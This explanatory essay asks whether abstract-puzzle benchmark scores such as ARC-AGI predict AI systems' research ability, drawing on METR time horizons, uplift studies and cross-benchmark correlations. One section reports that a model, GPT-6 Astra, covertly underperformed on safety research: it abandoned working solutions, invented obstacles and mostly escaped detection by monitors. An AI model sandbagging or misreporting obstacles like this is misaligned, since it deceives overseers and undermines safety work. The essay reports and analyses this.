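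The foundation's launch paper offers a better explanation. It argues that current models can automate work in any field where they already have enough knowledge and something can check exactly whether an answer is correct. The paper describes this dependence on knowledge as strange, because it holds that people's reasoning is not tied to what they know in the same way. Mathematics meets both conditions, since models have read an enormous amount of it and a computer can check a proof line by line. The games deliberately exclude learned knowledge and give little feedback before the end of a level. If the paper is right, it is not surprising that GPT-5.6 Sol is excellent at proofs and poor at unfamiliar games.

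This account also implies that success at proofs may not carry over to fields where answers can't be checked exactly. The foundation's December view, as Faisal reports it, is partly limited in the same way, because it concerns open problems that people have already formalized.

Some of the four shared capabilities fit the proofs better than others. In a game, acquiring a goal means working out what the designer counts as winning. When Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, it was clear what would count as a proof. The model may have set intermediate goals, such as lemmas to prove, but that is closer to planning. Exploration also differs, because a wrong move in a game uses up part of a small allowance of moves, whereas a failed attempt at a lemma uses only computing time. A model can therefore succeed in mathematics with a great deal of the trial and error that ARC-AGI-3 was designed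 to penalize.

Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Claude's contribution was clearly enormous, but finding a way to answer the question is one of the main parts of research, and an expert did some of it here. The foundation works hard to keep human strategy out of its official game scores. By the same standard, the Riemann proof is evidence about a mathematician working with a model, and it doesn't show how far the model would have got by itself.

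The proofs are much stronger evidence of research ability than any puzzle score, because they are research, whereas a game score is at best a sign of the ability to do it. But they cover some parts of research better than others. The models showed that they can carry out a very long piece of reasoning and find ideas that people had missed. People had chosen the questions long before, though, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result with software that checks every step (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). So the models did not have to judge which questions are worth asking, or whether a result is sound when no program can check it.

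A more direct test of the claim about shared capabilities would be to give models the same set of unsolved mathematics problems, with the same computing budget and no human help, and count the proofs. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on the games as GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same harness. If the games and the proofs require the same skills, Opus 5 should also be clearly better at the unsolved problems. The test would need more than these two models to settle the question, but a dozen might be enough.

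### What the games leave out, and ARC-AGI-4

The foundation is more cautious about what a perfect score means than its remarks on the proofs might suggest. When it published the results for GPT-6 Astra, it called them a major milestone and a step change in what the best models can do, but repeated that solving the whole benchmark would not prove that a system had general intelligence. It said the games are narrow in scope and format, their rules are deterministic, and both the rules and the goals are closed-ended, so they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

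ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, which is an important difference from laboratory research. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, so a single observation can refute a proposed rule, and a player who ignores a discrepancy is making a mistake. Harnesses that require a program to reproduce the whole record depend on this. In a laboratory, even a correct theory won't reproduce every measurement exactly, because instruments drift and samples vary, so researchers have to decide which discrepancies to ignore.

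ARC-AGI-3 also differs from research in that the player knows a solution exists, as with the grid puzzles, while a researcher often does not. The player must infer a hidden goal, which the grid puzzles did not measure, but someone else has still chosen that goal.

The foundation wants ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to address part of this with tasks that require new ideas. In September the foundation was also considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

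Such tasks will be difficult to score. All three existing benchmarks work because the designer knows the right answer, or at least what counts as winning, and can compare a model with people who solved the same task. This means a solver only has to rediscover what the designer already knows. When nobody knows the answer, someone has to judge whether a new idea is any good, which will be slower and less certain than counting moves. Mathematics partly avoids this problem because a computer can check a new proof. A test based on new proofs would be much more like research than a puzzle is, but it would be hard to exclude learned knowledge, which has been a goal of the ARC benchmarks since 2019.

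## Direct measures of AI systems doing AI research

GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of an old conjecture shows that a model can do original mathematics, but a few proofs are not enough to rank a dozen models by research ability. Testing whether puzzle scores predict research ability requires a measure on which models differ, as employees differ in their job ratings and scientists in their publications. The best-developed measures cover AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Many of them come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some of METR's studies test a model working alone, while others test how much faster people, or a whole company, make progress with a model's help.

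### Seven tasks for experts and agents

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of AI agents with human experts. Both groups worked on seven machine-learning problems under the same conditions, with a starting solution, a computer with one to six high-end chips, and a way to score their progress. One problem was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and 24% of these matched or beat a strong solution that the researchers had prepared.

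With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but they produced new ones over ten times as fast as people did, and a few were excellent. Each model found a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried.

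Suppose that one half-hour run in 20 produces an excellent solution (an invented figure). An agent can make 16 runs in eight hours, and the chance that at least one of them is excellent is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

The agent benefits from making 16 runs only because the scoring identifies the best one. Someone who chose one of the 16 at random would get an excellent solution 5% of the time. Most research has no such scoring, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their problems had clearer objectives and faster feedback than real research engineering.

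### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long skilled people need for the task, however long the model takes. METR has people complete a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs each model on the same ones. Models fail more often as the tasks get longer, roughly along a curve such as

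chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time people need, h is the model's horizon and b describes how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1 (an invented value), a model with a 40-hour horizon completes 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. It would still fail one in five of the jobs that take a person a little over a day, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand the model a week's work.

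*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons for early 2026 of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the task collection as nearly saturated, even after an expansion.

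In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year.

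The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the original analysis allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours could then be 17 hours or 92. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor.

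An error that varied with task length would be worse. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range the usual assumption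 holds fairly well, so this is a reason to distrust the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

Pass marks cause a different problem: they can make two models look equally good at AI R&D when one does much better work, which would hide a real relation between research ability and puzzle scores. Minxuan Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored eight benchmarks of agents doing programming, data science and machine-learning engineering. On one benchmark, the ten best systems tied when Hu graded them by whether they beat the median human, although their contest scores differed. In a rerun of another, models that had tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the underlying measurement.

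Longer tasks resemble research more closely, but someone else still defines each task and decides what counts as finishing it. A model with a one-year time horizon on tasks like these might be an excellent engineer and still not know which problems to work on.

### Tasks that no program can mark

METR's November update also tested judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Designing an evaluation is much like starting a research project, because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and how to stop a system from scoring well without it. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

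Press accounts of the design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment.

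The first two statements can both be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful. A reviewer might take a design seriously even if it isn't good enough for METR to run. Faisal's version is harder to reconcile with Opus 5.5's rating, unless a borderline result doesn't count as clearing the bar. The quoted ratings are the better guide because they are apparently METR's own words. By those ratings, models improved considerably in a year and the best are now near a minimum standard, but METR's staff have yet to see a design they would want to use.

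Philosophy is a stranger choice for a study of AI R&D. Presumably METR wanted arguments that a person can judge but a computer can't check. The result is therefore informative about judgment in general, but a model could grade philosophy badly and still be good at noticing flaws in machine-learning experiments.

Training methods are a likely explanation for the gap. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for attempts that succeed. This is easy when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and hard when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. The research organization Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, but this is weak evidence because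 the benchmark has only about a year of scores from before the current kind of reasoning model appeared.

Models also do worse at real office work than one would expect from their benchmark scores. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees actually assigned than on those in METR's original collection. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

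People disagree about whether this means the models lack judgment or lack information that every employee has, such as what the boss really wants and what the team tried last year. Epoch could test this by giving the same files and instructions to experts from outside the organization. If the experts also fell short, missing context would be the better explanation.

There is some evidence that models can judge research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The question has a definite answer, since someone can try both ideas and compare the results, and past results can serve as training data. Most people would call this research taste, although the systems only had to choose between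 existing ideas. The experiment suggests that models are weak at judgment mainly where nobody has recorded the right answers, and that some kinds of judgment may improve quickly once somebody does.

METR's Matt Putz expects that trends in AI performance on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. A person has to read and rate every attempt, which is slow, and raters disagree, as supervisors do when they rate employees.

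### How much faster people work

Researchers rarely leave a model to work alone, so it also makes sense to measure how much they get done with its help. In early 2025, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI made the developers 20% slower. The developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

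METR started a larger study with newer tools in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The study therefore missed the people who expected the most help, and probably underestimated the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR concludes in its progress report that the newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can't show by how much.

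METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) avoids the first problem by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning which model they use. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

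The figure compares two models from the same year. If Opus 4.6 also helps, the gain over working without AI is larger. But reaching a given result 1.8 times as fast doesn't mean the final result is 1.8 times as good. Improvements to a script usually get harder to find, so the Fable users may have gained much less in their remaining 3.6 hours. METR calls the study a pilot, and it covers only one task, which METR chose and which can be scored by timing. The study provides little evidence about whether Fable 5 would help someone decide which script was worth speeding up.

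A large gain in speed can also bring a much smaller gain in value. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about the two separately, defining value by what the person, their team or its leaders would find valuable. Someone who uses AI to make an attractive chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but they might never have bothered to make the chart by hand.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

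The broadest criterion is how quickly a company's models improve. A small team at METR studied this for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

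In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says "before" means March 2024 to October 2025 and gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica reports that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes models Anthropic has not released, and these affect the result. Mowshowitz points out that with public models only, one could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump with the Mythos model.

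METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Because the 80% is a share of the acceleration, AI's absolute contribution remains uncertain and depends on how much the pace has increased. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace would be 1.2 without it. If the pace rose only to 1.3, AI added 0.24.

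Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. METR writes that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

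In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about AI R&D. METR thought a staff survey the report relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing. METR's willingness to reject Anthropic's arguments gives some reason to trust the later finding, but less than seeing the data would.

### From a company's progress to a researcher's

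Cotra argues that AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress, because models improve through more training compute as well as better methods. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress (an invented split) and compute keeps growing as before. Methods then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods used to provide two thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

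Researchers also need compute for experiments. Suppose that the rate at which they find better methods is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

With compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress requires four times as much labor, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the rate, which implies a four- to ninefold speed-up in labor. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's guess for today's labor speed-up is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but METR's early trial showed that people can badly misjudge such speed-ups.

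In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) instead used code output to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the simplest economic model gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the model assumes. Kwa settled on about 2.5, since AI may write wordier code and people may use it to produce code of little value. Kwa's colleagues partly disagree.

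To convert the researchers' speed-up into the company's overall progress, Kwa borrowed an estimate that gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. A speed-up of 2.8 then multiplies overall progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling overall progress would require a speed-up of about 3.5, much less than Cotra's ten. Model improvements between July and November may account for some of the difference, but most of it comes from the assumptions, and nobody has measured the exponents well. The calculations support the view that AI saves Anthropic's researchers a lot of time, but they can't show which parts of research it is doing.

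Anthropic addressed that question in April, in a document on its Mythos Preview model that Kwa quotes. It described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and well short of a doubling. By November, according to Cotra, the company was telling investors that it might imminently reach its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is a doubling. The estimates change fast, but we can't tell from a higher estimate alone whether the acceleration now includes research judgment.

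### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate.

Model raters can cover far more work than people could read, but they may share the weaknesses of the model they rate. If Claude is poor at recognizing which step of a project needed the most judgment, it may rate Claude as having led work in which a person made the decisive choice. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of the same projects. Even if the exact figure is wrong, the increase from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be explained by rater error alone.

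If researchers had stopped doing 26% of the work while the rest took as long as before, they would finish everything 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. That is far below Kwa's estimate and even further below Cotra's. Most of the speed-up, if it is real, must therefore come from Claude helping with work that people still lead. The share also depends on what managers choose to delegate, so a cautious company could have a very capable model and a low share.

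Chan and colleagues object to relying on benchmarks for similar reasons. They divide AI R&D into four stages: coming up with ideas and setting priorities, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering and largely omit the first stage. A high score also doesn't show how much more a company gets done by using the model, since people have to fit it into their work and catch its errors.

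One proposal lists 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside groups to track, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing power, and how often it uses AI for high-stakes decisions. No single metric is reliable, so the proposal recommends reading several together. For example, if a company's researchers stopped writing code and spent their days choosing experiments and checking results, while the company kept hiring as many of them as before, that would suggest that models had taken over the engineering and that judgment was now in shortest supply. If the company employed fewer researchers but kept producing results, models would probably be supplying some of the judgment too.

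### Output that falls short of ability

All of these measures record what a model produces, which may be less than it can produce. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In a later comparison of matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research.

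The matched tasks should have required about the same ability, but output fell by well over a third when the description changed. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and it argues that an open refusal would have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. It has not found the exact cause, and its monitors mostly failed to detect the behavior.

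People also produce less than they are able to when they try less hard, but here the shortfall depends on the research subject and the model. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no shortfall. If research ability were measured by safety research alone, GPT-6 Astra would therefore look less able relative to the older model than it is, and a puzzle that ranked the two correctly by ability would appear to rank them badly.

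### The parts of research that puzzles reach

The direct measures give an uneven picture of research ability, and the puzzles cover only part of it:

| Part of research | What models could do by late 2026 | What puzzles require |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Near a minimum standard at designing evaluations, with none that METR's staff considered useful; sometimes better than experts at picking the stronger of two ideas | Nothing, since the designer has chosen the problem |
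| Finding a way to answer it | Strong when a program can score each attempt | Guessing a rule and, in ARC-AGI-3, deciding which move to try |
| Carrying out the work | Software tasks that take people about a week | Minutes of work on a grid, or a longer series of moves in a game |
| Judging the result | Strong when a program can check it; worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments | Checking a rule against examples that are never wrong |

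The puzzles mainly test skills in which models are already strong. ARC tasks and games have exact answers, so developers can train models on similar ones, as they do with code and mathematics. If that training caused the recent gains in puzzles, code and mathematics, higher puzzle scores are a sign that it works on checkable problems. They are much weaker evidence that a model has become better at deciding what to study, which the puzzles don't test.

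Judgment may be improving too. METR's rating of evaluation design went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year when the best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 100%. But nearly every measure of AI has risen this year, so this is weak evidence that ARC-AGI-3 scores predict judgment.

Comparing models at one moment would be more informative, but a correlation can be calculated only if both measures vary. With memory features switched on, all the leading models now have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The leading models' scores still differ on the standard harness, so the greater need is for a finer measure of design quality. Reviewers could rate designs from a dozen models and from people on a ten-point scale, without knowing who made which. If the models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 also produced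 the best designs, that would be direct evidence that the puzzles predict judgment as well as execution.

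## Comparing puzzle scores with other measures across many models

The AI cases so far have each involved one system or a handful. Calculating a validity coefficient requires many models, each with a puzzle score and some measure of research ability. Researchers have found that scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated across hundreds of models. However, few of these analyses include ARC, and much of the correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything.

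### One dimension behind most benchmarks

Gilles Gignac had estimated how closely scores on Raven's matrices follow the general factor in people. In 2024 he and David Ilić applied the same methods to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the average correlation between pairs of these tests was 0.73. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto also reduced models' benchmark scores to a few dimensions, which they used to predict how models would do on other tasks, including agent tasks.

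The usual summary of such data is the share of variance that lies along a single dimension. If k benchmarks all correlate r with one another, that share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73 between them, one number per model would capture 75% of the differences between models' scores.

Later analyses cover newer models. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard, so the two are not independent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used published scores for models up to 2025. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider mixture of benchmarks and estimates many missing scores. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models the kind of cognitive tests psychologists give people.

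| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | about 66% |
| Zhu | 96, counting reasoning settings separately | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least eight scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half |
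| *CogBattery* | 54 | human-style cognitive tests | 39% |

The share of variance on the first dimension and the number of dimensions both clearly depend on the choice of tests. Zhu's data support only one dimension by the usual statistical rule, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to the first dimension and keeps up to three.

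Krakauer argues that specialized abilities lie beneath the general one, partly because most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative after he removes the first dimension. These correlations average −0.24, but removing a dimension on which five benchmarks weigh about equally forces the average to be close to −1/4, regardless of the models' abilities. Zhu has better evidence that one dimension doesn't capture everything. One dimension predicts 77% of the variance in scores on benchmarks of paid professional and agentic work, and three predict 81%.

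These results make it plausible that ARC scores correlate with scores on other benchmarks, but they don't show it. Neither Zhu's 12 benchmarks nor Krakauer's five include abstract puzzles. Krakauer's wider data include a test called ARC, but it is an unrelated set of school science questions. In Epoch AI's analysis, ARC-AGI is not among the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of the first dimension. This is little evidence about ARC-AGI-1, which falls outside the analysis because it dates from 2019.

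### How the Epoch Capabilities Index treats ARC

The Epoch Capabilities Index does include ARC. Epoch AI built it to compare models that have taken different tests, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope describes how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, choosing the combination of values that fits them best. The units are arbitrary, so it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

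ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI illustrates the difference by giving both benchmarks a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 140 on the index should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability well, but only within a narrow range of the index. The slope does not measure how closely ARC-AGI scores follow the index, because the method estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark.

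According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The benchmarks include ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but not ARC-AGI-3. They also include METR's time horizons and PostTrainBench, in which agents try to improve a language model by training it further.

Correlating ARC scores with the index therefore partly correlates ARC with itself. A model can enter the index with as few as four scores. Even if four benchmarks were uncorrelated with each other, each would correlate 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5 with their average. In its analysis of benchmark correlations, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks that go into it, which it says is to be expected. A fair test would compare ARC scores with an index recalculated without ARC.

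### ARC scores and time horizons

Nobody seems to have published a study of how ARC scores correlate with time horizons or with benchmarks of AI R&D. The closest work is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index. In that paper, models' overall capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of their time horizons. Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that shared at least five models with METR's data. A test of graduate-level science questions reached 75%. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

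*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) directly compares models' ARC scores with votes on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The models that scored higher on ARC were often not the ones people preferred. This is weak evidence about research ability, since people can prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

For two Claude models, it is easy to put an ARC score next to a time horizon. The ARC scores come from Vahdati and colleagues and the horizons, which are METR's, from Lewis (2026), in *General capability*:

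| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 293 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 719 minutes |

The correlation is exactly 1, as it would be for any two models when one scores higher than the other on both measures. The same company released both models within three months, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very imprecise. The table is compatible with almost any relation between puzzle scores and research ability.

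The ARC Prize Foundation and METR have both tested more models than these, but matching their results requires checking the model version and reasoning setting. The ARC-AGI-2 score of 54.2% that Vahdati and colleagues give for GPT-5.2 belongs to the Pro version, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists only "GPT-5.2". ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports ARC-AGI-2 scores from 46.0% to 61.4% for the same model, depending on the reasoning setting. That difference is about half the gap between the two Claude models.

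DeepSeek's model would be a useful addition to the table. At its highest setting, it came within eight points of Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 and cost $0.04 per task. If its time horizon were close to 12 hours, that would be evidence that puzzle scores predict ability at longer work. A time horizon of one hour would mean that two models with similar puzzle scores differ greatly at such work.

### How release dates create correlations

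A longer table would still have a serious problem, which the example below illustrates with six invented models, two released on each of three dates. Each model has a puzzle score and a research score out of 100. The last two columns show how far each score is above or below the average for models released on the same date.

| Model | Release | Puzzle | Research | Puzzle, relative to date | Research, relative to date |
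|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | early 2025 | 20 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| B | early 2025 | 30 | 20 | +5 | +5 |
| C | late 2025 | 45 | 40 | −5 | 0 |
| D | late 2025 | 55 | 40 | +5 | 0 |
| E | mid-2026 | 70 | 70 | −5 | +5 |
| F | mid-2026 | 80 | 60 | +5 | −5 |

The overall averages are 50 for puzzles and 40 for research. To get the correlation, multiply each model's two distances from these averages and add up the results:

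(−30)(−30) + (−20)(−20) + (−5)(0) + (5)(0) + (20)(30) + (30)(20) = 2,500

The squared distances add up to 2,650 for puzzles and 2,600 for research, so the correlation is

2,500 ÷ √(2,650 × 2,600) = 0.95

Now suppose that someone has to choose between two models released on the same date. The one with the higher puzzle score is better at research in the first pair, equal in the second and worse in the third. The same calculation with the last two columns gives

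(−5)(−5) + (5)(5) + (−5)(0) + (5)(0) + (−5)(5) + (5)(−5) = 0

so the correlation is zero. The puzzle score predicts research very well across all six models only because it reveals roughly when each model came out, which anyone could look up.

In Krakauer's data on real benchmarks, a model's release date accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. If it accounted for 60% in each of two benchmarks and nothing else linked them, their scores would correlate at 0.6. The median correlation between the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared is 0.73. If release date also accounted for 60% of the variance in those benchmarks, controlling for it would reduce the correlation to (0.73 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or about 0.33.

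Epoch AI gives METR's time horizons as an example of the problem. They cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI adds that this helps explain some high correlations for time horizons and FrontierMath, even though current models differ on both. The wide range of models probably also inflates the 85% and 97% figures from Ho and colleagues.

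Release dates explain only part of the general dimension, however. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first dimension's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first dimension's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's sample was small, so the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark thus tend to do so on others. This makes it more likely that ARC scores have some predictive value among models of the same age, but much less than the raw correlations suggest.

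Zhu points out that newer models really are better, so adjusting for date removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time. The adjustment is right for someone choosing between current models, but it can't settle whether research ability rises when puzzle scores do, because it removes the rise from both.

### Too few models, too close together

Correlations based on few models are unreliable, and Epoch AI's analysis accepts pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.98. With 20 models, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.9.

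These intervals assume that the models are independent, which they aren't. One model at three reasoning settings can appear as three entries, and a company's successive models share much of their data and methods. The 54 models in *CogBattery* come from 23 families. If a company's models are good at both puzzles and programming, a table with ten of them will seem to confirm the connection ten times, although the company may simply have worked on both.

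Training on the puzzles themselves also makes scores harder to compare. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, and that other leading models probably had similar exposure. If companies differ in how much they do this, their models' scores will differ for reasons unrelated to research ability. *PotARCin* also reports that GPT-5.4 solved 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks in both. The total is therefore fairly stable, but a model's result on a particular puzzle is weaker evidence of its abilities than it seems.

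Scores near 0% or 100% don't help in comparing models. In May 2025, according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, no leading model scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2, while comparable models scored between 20% and 50% on ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so the test separated the leading models for little more than a year. According to METR's page, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Few leading models came out while both measures could separate them, and METR does not test every leading model.

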